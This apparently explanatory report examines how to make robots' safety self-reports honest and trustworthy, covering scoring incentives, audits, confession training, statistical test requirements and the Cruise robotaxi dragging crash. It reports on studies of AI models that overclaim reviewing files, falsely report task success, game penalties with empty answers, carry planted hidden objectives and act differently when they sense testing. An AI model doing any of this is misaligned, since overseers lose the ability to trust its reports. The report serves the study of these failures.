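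These calculations assume that the trainers know how a stopped mission would have ended. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that when a forecast determines the action, trainers see only the outcome of that action, and a standard proper scoring rule no longer produces truthful reports. Suppose the trainers count every stopped mission as free of accidents. A robot with a true risk of 4 per cent then has an expected penalty of 0.0384 if it reports truthfully and carries on. If it reports slightly more than 5 per cent and stops, the penalty is about 0.0025, so the score by itself favours a false alarm. In a simulator, trainers could continue the stopped mission to score the forecast, but the robot would then learn the simulator's risks, which may differ from those at sea.

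The conflict between score and task disappears if the rewards match the limit. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) shows that a proper scoring rule is equivalent to the payoff from making the best decision for the forecast. For a 5 per cent limit, setting c = 19 makes stopping the best decision whenever the risk is above 5 per cent. A robot with a 10 per cent risk would then lose 1 on average by carrying on, so it would have no reason to report 5 per cent.

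*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for forecasters who have a stake in the decision that follows. Robot engineers have an advantage over someone who pays a human expert, because they set the robot's stake in the decision when they write its reward. But for very low limits, matching the rewards requires the same huge accident penalties as before.

### Keeping the task reward away from the report

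Another remedy is to score the report and the task separately. Otherwise, a penalty for failing can also discourage the robot from admitting the failure. Feng, Goodman and colleagues studied this problem in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), using language models that had to reach a target number by combining four others. Their training method compares several attempts at one problem and makes the text of the better ones more likely. An honest "this attempt failed" appears only in failed attempts, so training makes those words less likely along with the faulty arithmetic.

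In a tiny pilot with three pairs of training runs, shielding the report from the task reward raised the share of failures that the model admitted by an average of 19 percentage points. Shielding removes a penalty for honesty but doesn't add a reward for it. OpenAI's work on "confessions" goes further, and Feng and colleagues cite it as an example of explicitly rewarding a separate reporting channel. Any such reward requires a person or software to judge whether the report is true.

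The separation also has to work in the other direction. If trainers use honest reports to punish the conduct they reveal, they again give the robot a reason not to report honestly. *hacktrace* (2026) describes models trained to write code under a penalty based on their own reports of cheating. The share of empty answers rose from 41 per cent at step 120 of training to 90 per cent at step 360. With a different method of detecting cheating, the share was between 17 and 26 per cent. A model that gives an empty answer has no cheating to report, just as a robot that stays in its dock has no accidents to report.

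### Paying for justified stops

If stopping earns s instead of 0, the robot gains by reporting "safe" only when its risk is below (1 − s)/(1 + c). With c = 10, a risk limit of 1 in 1,000 requires s = 0.989. But a robot can also fail to complete its mission without causing harm. The simulated valve-turning robot had at most a 96 per cent chance of completing its mission, so at that value of s it would earn more by stopping every time.

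Trainers could instead reward a stop only if the robot can justify it with evidence. Bottman and Oblomkov tested a close equivalent with models that judged short Python programs. The answer "correct" received a reward of b without any check, as a report of "safe" might. The answer "buggy" received a reward of r, but only if the model also supplied an input on which the program failed. If the model's evidence passes the check with probability p, an honest answer about a buggy program receives an average reward of pr, so models should remain honest through training when pr is greater than b. For one of the code models, p was 0.735, so r had to be at least 1.36 times b.

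This rule predicted the results fairly well across seven combinations of model and task. Honesty had not collapsed by the end of any run where pr was greater than b, though it sometimes dipped earlier. It could also survive when pr was slightly below b, because the models got better at finding evidence. In nine matched pairs of runs in that range, honesty survived in five of the runs that used a real check. It collapsed in all nine of the runs that rewarded the honest answer at random, even though the average reward was the same at the start.

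Rewarding proven faults too heavily causes false alarms. When pr was three times b, the two code models labelled only 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs as correct, down from 80 and 74 per cent before training. For robots, this remedy would work well for faults that leave clear evidence, such as a sensor that delivers half its usual readings, but less well for vague signs of trouble. If the robot could prove only 30 per cent of real dangers, the reward for a justified stop would have to be more than 3.3 times the reward for reporting "safe".

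### Auditing a sample of reports

Checking every report may be too expensive, so trainers might check a random sample and heavily punish any false reports they find. In the earlier example with c = 10, a robot with an 8 per cent risk gains 0.12 by reporting "safe". If trainers check one report in 100, the penalty for a false report must exceed 12, which is more than the penalty for an accident.

An auditor cannot confirm an 8 per cent risk from one mission, but the robot's logs can show whether it inspected a weld it claims to have inspected. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of check on 12 language models that reviewed collections of files, comparing each final report with a record of what the model had opened. In 68 per cent of 1,140 runs, the model had not opened every file. Of the reports from those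 runs, 80 per cent were misleading because they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap. The models did not need better prediction to report the gap correctly, because their own records showed which files they had opened.

Auditors have to examine the records. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an evaluator who credits a claimed achievement without checking the records rewards the report rather than the work, and that training on such evaluations may reinforce false reports. If a robot can recognise an audit, it may report honestly in the audited sample but not on the other 99 missions.

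### Training models to admit errors

It is also possible to train honesty directly, with examples. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, did this with GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI:

1. They generated 385 school-level questions, each with a right and a wrong answer.
2. They made two training conversations from each question. The model answers correctly in one and wrongly in the other.
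3. In both conversations, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model replies honestly.
4. After training, the researchers gave the model a task with a hidden objective, such as sharing a user's location with an outside address, and told it to keep the objective secret.
5. They then questioned the model about what it was doing.

The untrained model always denied having a hidden objective. The trained model nearly always admitted to one when it had one, and falsely claimed one in at most 1 per cent of the cases where it had none. This raised the F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives detected with the share of admissions that are correct, from 0 to 0.98. The trained model still carried out its hidden objectives about as often as before.

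In further experiments, most of the effect disappeared when Li and colleagues trained the model only on the admissions, and not on producing the wrong answers itself. The effect also mostly disappeared on very hard questions when the "honest" reply matched the correct answer but contradicted what the model believed. Similarly, if trainers label a robot's report dishonest whenever an accident follows, they may penalize the robot for reporting what its sensors showed.

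An important weakness, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the experiment does not fully separate honesty from weaker obedience. The model's instructions told it to keep the secret, so it disobeyed them whenever it confessed. In a separate test, training reduced how often the model obeyed its standing instructions when a user contradicted them, from 72 to 61 per cent. Another limitation is that the hidden objectives were written in the instructions, whereas a robot's bad habits would come from training.

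Later work tested behaviour that models had learned. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own hidden behaviour. It detected all seven of the planted behaviours. An earlier method, from *Introspection Adapters* (2026), missed some of the seven and consistently reported wrong behaviours instead. The newer add-on roughly halved the rate of invented reports but did not eliminate them. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) covers 14 models with planted behaviours and found that confession rates varied greatly with the behaviour and the wording of the question. A comparison model with no planted behaviour also produced a specific, sinister and entirely false confession. A robot that did this would raise false alarms with convincing details.

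### The same training, different honesty

Honest reporting can also vary widely between models that went through the same training. Feng and colleagues started with a small model that admitted 68 per cent of its failures and trained it 20 separate times, rewarding only correct answers. The final models solved between 34 and 49 per cent of the problems, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 per cent. The average share was 63 per cent, close to the original model's, so the average alone would not have shown this variation.

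Very small differences were enough to change how often failures were admitted. In one test, the researchers changed only how the computer divided up the calculations, which slightly altered the rounding, and the share of admitted failures ranged from 19 to 85 per cent across six versions. If robots behave similarly, testing the honesty of one trained robot would reveal little about a retrained copy, even if both did the job equally well.

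Feng and colleagues think the variation arises because the reward leaves reporting almost unconstrained. They saw the same variation in the use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question", when training didn't determine where it belonged. When they tied the phrase to an explicit marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Penalising the models for drifting from their original behaviour on failed attempts also made admissions much more consistent. The penalty reduced task performance in the small models, while a larger model improved slightly.

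### Awareness of being tested

A model that can tell when someone is checking may report honestly only during checks. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported in September 2025 that awareness of being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent in one experimental training run.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a test of whether such awareness matters. Researchers used invented documents to make a model believe either that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while the company's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. A model from late in training broke its promise far more often when it believed that the grader rewarded completion. Its behaviour therefore depended strongly on what it expected the grader to reward, even when the leadership wanted something else.

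A robot could pick up similar clues, since a test tank looks different from the seabed. Trainers could make tests more realistic or audit real missions without warning, but they would have trouble proving that the robot could not tell when it was being checked.

### Tests on simulated robots

Almost all of this evidence comes from language models that answer questions or write code, so applying it to robots is an inference. The closest tests put language models in control of simulated robots and measured the models' reports, but did not train the models to be honest.

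*Done, But Not Sure* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,000 household tasks each. The robot had to find objects, move them or check whether a lamp was on, using only camera images. It had to end each task with a report, such as "success", "fail" or "off", which software compared with the true state of the simulated house. The report was false in 25 per cent of tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 54 per cent for GPT-5.4 and 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. In a smaller set of tests, *From Language to Action* (2026) also found that models controlling a simulated robot sometimes treated failed tasks as successful.

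For the ten models that Chen and colleagues examined closely, 65 to 88 per cent of false success reports came when the robot had made no progress. When they added signals that an object was out of reach or the robot's path was blocked, Claude Sonnet 4's false reports fell by 23 percentage points. But the share of tasks it both completed and reported correctly rose by less than one percentage point, partly because it more often ran out of time without reporting anything.

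Chen and colleagues cannot tell whether the models misjudged the situation, which would be a failure of prediction, or used "success" as a default way to end the task, which would be a failure of reporting. The two failures need different remedies. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) offers a way to separate them, so far only for software, by giving a model an explicit message that a tool has failed and then checking what the model reports. A similar test for robots could record in the robot's log that the gripper had closed on nothing. If the robot still reported that it was holding the valve handle, poor vision would not explain the false report.

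## How much evidence a robot's safety report needs

Even a robot with every incentive to report truthfully will sometimes be wrong, and its operator needs to know how often. Tests must show which hazards the self-check covers, how often it misses them, whether its warnings come in time, and whether the robot responds to them safely.

An overall miss rate can hide a hazard that the self-check never detects. If weak batteries cause 95 per cent of unsafe missions and fishing nets cause the rest, a self-check that detects every weak battery and no nets has an overall miss rate of 5 per cent, but a miss rate of 100 per cent for nets. Engineers therefore need a list of serious hazards and a separate miss rate for each.

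A warning that comes too late should count as a miss. If an underwater robot needs three metres to stop, a correct alarm two metres from a pipeline comes too late to help. The robot's response to an alarm needs its own tests because it can cause an accident even when the alarm was right. A robot that halts in a corridor, for example, may block the only way out.

The right measure of reliability also depends on what the system does. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, suggest counting failures per hour for a system that continuously controls something dangerous. For a safety system that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, they suggest the probability of failure on demand. A robot's self-check is like the shutdown system, because it is needed only when something has gone wrong.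 Thousands of uneventful missions can show how often it raises false alarms, but not how often it misses a danger.

### What a "safe" report is worth

Suppose that 1 mission in 1,000 is unsafe, and that the self-check has a miss rate of 5 per cent and a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Over 100,000 missions, it would produce these reports:

| | Report of "safe" | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 100 unsafe missions | 5 | 95 |
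| 99,900 safe missions | 94,905 | 4,995 |

Without a report, the risk is 1 in 1,000. After a report of "safe", it falls to 5 in 94,910, or about 1 in 19,000. However, only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9 per cent, are real.

Lowering each error rate improves a different part of this result. Reducing the miss rate to 0.5 per cent would lower the risk after a "safe" report to about 1 in 190,000, but about 98 per cent of alarms would still be false. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.5 per cent instead would lower the share of alarms that are false to 84 per cent and leave the risk after a "safe" report almost unchanged.

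People who hear mostly false alarms tend to respond late or ignore them, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. If operators overrode half of the alarms in this example, more than 50 unsafe missions would go ahead instead of 5. Littlewood and Strigini write that an alarm system's effect on risk depends on its interface and the operators' training, as well as its misses and false alarms.

A robot that stops automatically avoids this problem, but it would abandon about one mission in 20. If someone had to fetch it each time and had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being injured, the 5,090 alarms would lead to about five injuries. The safety case should include those injuries as well as the 95 unsafe missions that the alarms interrupted.

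### How many tests are enough

If a failure has probability p in each test, the chance of n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below p, engineers need enough tests to bring this chance down to 5 per cent:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

| Claim | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| The self-check misses fewer than 5% of dangers | 59 unsafe events |
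| Fewer than 1 mission in 1,000 fails | 2,995 missions |
| A safety system fails on fewer than 1 in 10,000 demands | 29,956 demands |
| Fewer than 1 failure in a billion hours | about 3 billion hours |

The confidence level describes the test. A self-check that misses at least 5 per cent of dangers in the long run would have at most a 5 per cent chance of catching all 59 in the test.

If only 1 mission in 1,000 is unsafe, a robot will need about 59,000 missions to encounter 59 unsafe events. The events must also be independent. Fifty-nine encounters with the same patch of mud, on the same day and with the same dirty sensor, provide little more evidence than one.

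Many good self-checks would fail this test. One with a true miss rate of 1 per cent, a fifth of what the claim allows, has a 45 per cent chance of missing at least one of the 59 events. After one miss, the engineers would need 93 events in total to support the same claim. They should choose the size of the test in advance and allow for some misses, because if they keep testing until the result looks good, the stated confidence will be wrong.

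By the same formula, small demonstrations provide little evidence. The fault-diagnosing ontology from Heriot-Watt passed all five of its test cases. Even if these had been independent samples of real faults, the true miss rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. For the three simulated faults in the group's larger demonstration, the upper limit is 63 per cent.

### One failure in a billion hours

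The strictest claim in the table comes from aviation. Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, and note that it excludes software faults. The requirement is less extreme than it looks, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

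A single machine would need about 342,000 years to accumulate 3 billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) gives a similar calculation for software with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. Because one failure is weak evidence, testers would have to wait for three, which would take 342 years on average, to have little chance of either rejecting good software or accepting software ten times worse.

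Engineers can also fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, but the gains shrink as testing continues. When Littlewood and Strigini applied this method to failure data from a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the software less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

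Butler and Finelli extrapolated in this way from six experimental programs. Even if the trend continued, which is a generous assumption, finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

A robot in an extreme environment may not need such a low failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant needs separate protection as well. A company could support the 1-in-10,000 figure with about 30,000 realistic tests. Requirements have since risen. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that the protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion.

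In the same article, they reject the common reading that their earlier work set a fixed limit on what engineers can demonstrate. Engineers can gather far stronger evidence about a protection system with a few lines of code and no operating system than about an air traffic control network. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available and how much experience engineers have with similar systems.

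Experts have drawn opposite conclusions from these arguments. Some oppose using failure probabilities for design faults, because nobody can measure them, and would rather demand better engineering practices. Others use the same difficulty to defend aviation's approach, which sets no numerical requirement for software errors. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini summarised that approach as requiring a very low failure probability and then, since nobody can prove it, adopting "some other, insufficient method of certification". They reply to both groups that choosing between practices means judging which will lead to fewer accidents, so it involves probabilities whether or not anyone writes them down. This is a good reason to state a robot's claimed miss rate together with the confidence that the evidence supports, even when that confidence is very low.

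### What driverless cars have shown

Driverless cars provide the largest body of evidence about robots working without a person at the controls. Human drivers in America cause roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate is no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains this figure. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. Some stricter comparisons would require hundreds of billions of miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

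Ten years later, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, has almost reached the lowest of these distances. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that Waymo still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

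Less serious crashes are more common, so the record provides more evidence about them. In its own analysis of five metropolitan areas, Waymo (2026) found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The comparison depends on how Waymo estimates human crash rates. Clubic reports that Waymo adjusts the human figure for injury crashes by 32 per cent because people do not report every minor collision to the police.

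An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, supports the general finding. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). In Austin, however, the cars crashed 4 per cent more often than human drivers, according to Clubic. The institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

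A short accident-free record is much weaker evidence. The Business Times' *Singapore autonomous vehicles complete 35,600 rides accident-free in 9M 2026* (2026) describes 189,300 kilometres of passenger service without an accident. Human-driven vehicles in Singapore have 0.37 accidents per million kilometres, so a fleet as safe as these would have had about a 93 per cent chance of the same result. Showing that the driverless vehicles were safer would take about 8 million kilometres without an accident.

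Even a long safety record applies only to the conditions in which it was collected. Waymo's comparison covers surface streets. СЕГА's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026, after three entered a construction zone and another tried to get round police vehicles that were slowing traffic. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) counts 11 incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 9 November. Waymo said none caused a collision or an injury, but it recalled 4,488 vehicles and suspended freeway trips.

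Crash statistics also don't measure how reliable a self-check is, because they count crashes without recording how often the car recognised beforehand that it was in danger. To estimate the self-check's miss rate from driving data, an investigator would have to find the dangerous situations in the logs, including those that ended well by luck, and check whether the car raised an alarm in time.

### Simulation

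A simulator can run many missions at once and much faster than real time. Simulated missions can also be easier to score than sea trials, because the simulator records whether the robot was really in mud. After a sea trial, somebody has to work this out.

Butler and Finelli calculated when faster testing would be enough. For software that receives ten inputs a second, testing at normal speed would take over a million years to reach the first expected failure at their one-in-a-billion level. If the software received only one input a day and each test still took a tenth of a second, faster testing would cut the time to 1.3 years.

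A self-check that gives only one verdict per mission may still take a lot of computation to test, because the verdict could depend on hours of sensor readings, all of which the simulator has to generate. Butler and Finelli expected this sort of trade-off, since a system with fewer inputs usually does more work on each one. Littlewood and Strigini acknowledged in 2011 that modern computers have made much longer simulated tests practical, but they added that the main doubt is then about the test equipment and the software that judges whether each answer was correct.

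Doubt about the simulator's accuracy limits how low a risk the report can support, however many simulated missions the robot completes. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the simulator leaves out something important, such as the way silt sticks to a sensor, and that if it does, the robot fails on 1 real mission in 100. The overall risk of failure per mission is then at least 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, even after a billion simulated missions without a failure. Only real missions can reduce that 1 per cent, by showing whether the simulator predicts them correctly.

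### Deliberately caused faults

Engineers can avoid waiting for 59,000 missions by causing unsafe events themselves, a practice called fault injection. In a test tank, they could cloud the water, jam a thruster or freeze a sensor at its last reading, and see whether the robot raises an alarm in time.

Testing the self-check on deliberately caused dangers can greatly reduce the number of missions needed. Suppose a robot completes 2,995 ordinary missions without an unsafe event, then detects all 59 unsafe events that testers deliberately cause. We can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 mission in 1,000 is unsafe, and 95 per cent confident that the self-check misses fewer than 5 per cent of dangers. Together, these results give at least 90 per cent confidence that the robot will face an undetected danger on fewer than 1 mission in 20,000. Showing this directly, with 95 per cent confidence,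 would take about 60,000 missions.

This shortcut assumes that the self-check detects natural dangers as reliably as artificial ones. A sensor that freezes completely is easier to recognise than one that drifts over several weeks, and a hazard to the robot may also prevent the self-check from detecting it. Software faults are particularly hard to imitate. Littlewood and Strigini attribute software failures to specific, non-obvious combinations of events, whereas a mechanical part often fails under an identifiable stress that engineers can increase in a test.

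Someone other than the people who built the self-check should therefore choose the faults. An outside tester could take them from maintenance records and accident reports, vary their severity, and combine them at random moments. These tests would still cover only faults that somebody thought of, but it would be harder to pass them by designing the self-check around a known list.

Operators who first encounter the robot in such tests may learn to trust its alarms too much. If half of the test missions contain a fault and the self-check has 5 per cent error rates, 95 per cent of its alarms will be real, compared with 1.9 per cent on working missions.

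### Formal proof

A proof that a small monitor always halts the robot above a radiation threshold replaces an endless series of tests of that rule.

Littlewood and Strigini expected that better techniques would reduce mistakes in proofs, but they saw no such remedy for a model that does not match reality. In 2011 they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. Such data would let a certifier decide how much a proof should count.

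Their later article proposes a more precise use for proofs. A proof increases the probability that the software has no faults of a certain kind, but it does not establish a failure rate for software that does have faults. Conservative Bayesian inference, the method used for the valve-turning robot, needs this kind of probability as its starting point. However, a proof about software cannot justify confidence that a propeller will never break.

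Relying on proof also limits how engineers can design the robot. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only for systems designed with it in mind. A large neural network that processes camera images is a poor candidate for formal verification.

### Prior evidence

Engineers usually start with some evidence about a robot's safety. They may have built similar robots, used proven components or followed a method that worked before. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with test results, but Littlewood and Strigini show that the gain is often modest.

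They first consider an observer with no prior information about a system's failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the observer's probability that it will run for another t hours is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A robot that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without one, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million. If engineers can test for only 1,000 hours but want an even chance of a million more without a failure, they essentially have to believe the robot is that reliable before the test begins.

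Past successes with the same method provide some support for such a belief. If a method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, and the observer again starts with no information, the probability that the next one will also succeed is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight successes, this is 90 per cent. The formula assumes that the projects are alike. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, so experience with a robot that inspects pipelines may be weak evidence about one that turns valves. A company may also not know whether its earlier robots met the target, if the target is one failure in a million hours and each has run for only a few thousand.

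Standards provide another kind of prior evidence. IEC 61508, a widely used standard for safety-related electronics and software, recommends stricter engineering practices for more critical systems. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini were astonished that its users still did not agree on what following those practices proves about a system's reliability. The standard also recommends testing but, as *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, recognises that ultra-high reliability is hard to demonstrate by testing.

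### Retraining and software updates

All of these calculations assume that the robot stays the same. Lorenzo Strigini says in a comment on Kalra and Paddock that the inference holds only if neither the system nor the way people use it changes (quoted in Jones, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, 2025).

Robots change often. In May 2026 one of Waymo's cars stopped for an officer directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer, and the car drove forward into a collision. According to AutoSpies, Waymo rolled out a software fix from mid-September to early November. The fix may well have made the cars safer, but the miles driven before it are evidence about the old software.

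This matters more when the software changes often. Waymo's fleet added about 50 million miles from April through June, or roughly 17 million a month. If engineers updated the software monthly and discarded all earlier evidence each time, a month without a fatal crash would show only that the rate was below about 18 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 16 times the figure in Kalra and Paddock's calculation.

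Discarding all the evidence gathered before a repair is usually too pessimistic, since a small repair leaves most of a program unchanged. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much a bad repair can reduce reliability, and that the only apparent way to gain high confidence in a repair is to run the software for a long time afterwards. They cite evidence that some large programs eventually reach a point where the next repair is as likely to make them worse as better.

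Retraining a neural network is harder to assess than repairing a line of code, because it can change the whole network, so engineers cannot identify a part that stayed the same. If retrained robots vary as much as the language models that Feng and colleagues trained repeatedly, detecting 59 dangers before retraining would not support a claim about the robot afterwards. If the retrained robot detected all of 20 new dangers, engineers could claim only that its miss rate is below 14 per cent, unless they also relied on the old results.

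Engineers can reuse some of the old evidence by replaying recorded sensor data through the updated self-check. If the new version misses a danger that the old one caught, the update has failed. A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, especially after several updates, because developers who keep adjusting the software until it passes the same recordings are in effect training it on them. Replay also cannot test the robot's response, since a robot that moved differently would have recorded different data.

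Engineers have to measure the miss rate again even if the self-check stays the same while the rest of the robot learns. Suppose the valve-turning robot learns to approach the valves twice as fast. The self-check may still detect muddy water after five seconds, but the robot will have travelled twice as far into it by then, so warnings that came in time before the update may now come too late.

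## Errors the robot and its monitor share, and what a separate monitor changes

A robot most needs its self-check when it has made a mistake, but whatever caused the mistake may also make the self-check wrong. If silt on the camera hides a pipeline, the robot may steer into the pipeline while the self-check, using the same camera, reports that the way is clear. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, because one fault makes both the system and its check fail.

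### The cost of a shared cause

Suppose a robot's controller makes a dangerous error on 1 per cent of missions, and its self-check also fails on 1 per cent. If p is this probability and ρ is the correlation between the two kinds of failure, the chance that both happen on the same mission is:

p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the failures are independent (ρ = 0), they coincide on 1 mission in 10,000. With a correlation of 0.3, they coincide on about 31 in 10,000. Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be very hard to detect in test results, almost doubles the rate for independent failures.

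A correlation of 0.3 would result if 30 per cent of the controller's errors had a cause that also disabled the self-check. In 10,000 missions the controller makes 100 errors. The self-check misses the 30 with a shared cause and about 1 per cent of the other 70, or roughly 31 in total.

Improving the self-check's software would barely change this total. If the self-check missed 0.1 per cent of the errors with separate causes, instead of 1 per cent, it and the controller would still both fail on about 30 missions in 10,000. But if engineers added a different kind of sensor, so that only 3 per cent of the controller's errors had a shared cause, the total would fall to about 4.

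Ordinary tests can hide the problem. The self-check in this example fails on 1 per cent of all missions, but on 31 per cent of missions where the controller has made an error. Testers who deliberately cause faults should therefore include some that are likely to mislead both the controller and the self-check.

The controller and the self-check can also fail together when they share no parts. Suppose 1 mission in 30 takes place in murky water. The controller and the self-check use cameras from different makers, and each fails only in murky water, on 30 per cent of those missions. Each then fails on 1 per cent of missions overall. Even if their failures within the murky missions are independent, both fail on 9 per cent of those missions, or 30 in every 10,000 missions overall. A second camera is therefore little help here, and sonar would do better because it does not need clear water.

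Training can create shared errors too. The failure detectors for vision-language-action models take their input from inside the control network. If that network has never learned to tell a fishing net from weed, its internal values may be the same for both, in which case the detector can't tell them apart either.

### A robotaxi that drove on with a pedestrian underneath

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi with no passengers hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then started moving again with her trapped underneath.

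The fullest account comes from documents that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. They contain an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a heavily redacted technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, both of which worked for Cruise. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) advises readers to assume that the two reports present the company in the best possible light.

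The pedestrian had started across the road against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the taxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A Nissan with a human driver hit her there and threw her in front of the taxi.

| Seconds before (−) or after (+) the taxi hit her | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The taxi's software starts tracking the pedestrian |
| −4.8 | Its predictions for the Nissan and the pedestrian are consistent with a collision |
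| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 miles an hour |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her, and from then on detects her only intermittently |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The software commands the taxi to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 miles an hour |
| +1.78 | The taxi stops |
| +1.83 | It moves off again |
| +5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggers another stop |
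| +8.8 | The taxi comes to rest |

The taxi's collision detector correctly registered an impact. But it worked out which side of the taxi had been hit from the object tracking just before the impact, which had been losing the pedestrian for two seconds. At close range, the taxi's body hid most of her from its lidars, which measure distance with laser light. They detected only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi instead of in front of it, and classified the collision as a side impact.

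For a frontal collision, the software would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. For a side impact, it selected the less drastic response of pulling over to the outermost lane. The taxi was already in that lane, but its map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not treat the position as a place to stop. The taxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres), at up to 7.7 miles an hour.

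The taxi therefore misjudged where it had been hit and whether it had already reached a suitable place to stop. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. A health monitor like the Husky robot's, which checks for hot motors and weak batteries, would have detected no problem.

A camera on the taxi's left side recorded the pedestrian's feet and lower legs the whole time, and the software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Remote staff, who could see and hear the scene through the taxi's cameras and microphones, connected within about five seconds. By then the taxi was already pulling over, because its software had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping before it moved again.

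The check that finally stopped the taxi compared the rotation of its wheels. The pedestrian's legs were holding back the left rear wheel, so its rotation no longer matched that of the others. The software classified the mismatch as a loss of driving ability and stopped the taxi, which, according to Koopman, might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. The check worked without any information about a pedestrian because it did not depend on object tracking, but it reacted only after the taxi had been moving for four seconds.

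The car would not have dragged the pedestrian if a simpler rule had kept it stopped, after hitting anything that might be a person, until a human had looked. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) makes the same point about waiting for remote confirmation. The software could have followed such a rule, because it had detected the collision and its collision response treated every object other than a vehicle as a possible person. It went wrong only when it also tried to work out where the person was.

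Koopman's caution about the reports is justified. Exponent wrote in its summary that the taxi might not have been able to avoid the pedestrian even if it had reacted when the Nissan hit her. Yet Exponent also calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her would have avoided contact. That moment came more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her. The taxi's software had not reacted because it compared the predicted paths of the Nissan and the pedestrian with the taxi's path, but not with each other.

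### The company's own account

Cruise's first account of the crash also relied on incomplete evidence from the taxi. Within minutes, the taxi had sent a 14-second video that ended before the taxi moved off. This was still the longest video available when staff drafted a press statement that the taxi had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the pedestrian. They did not know this was untrue.

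Other evidence corrected the error. A contractor at the scene had found blood and skin two to three car lengths from where the taxi came to rest. At 3.45 the next morning, an engineer looked at data from the remote assistance centre and told colleagues that the taxi had moved with the pedestrian underneath.

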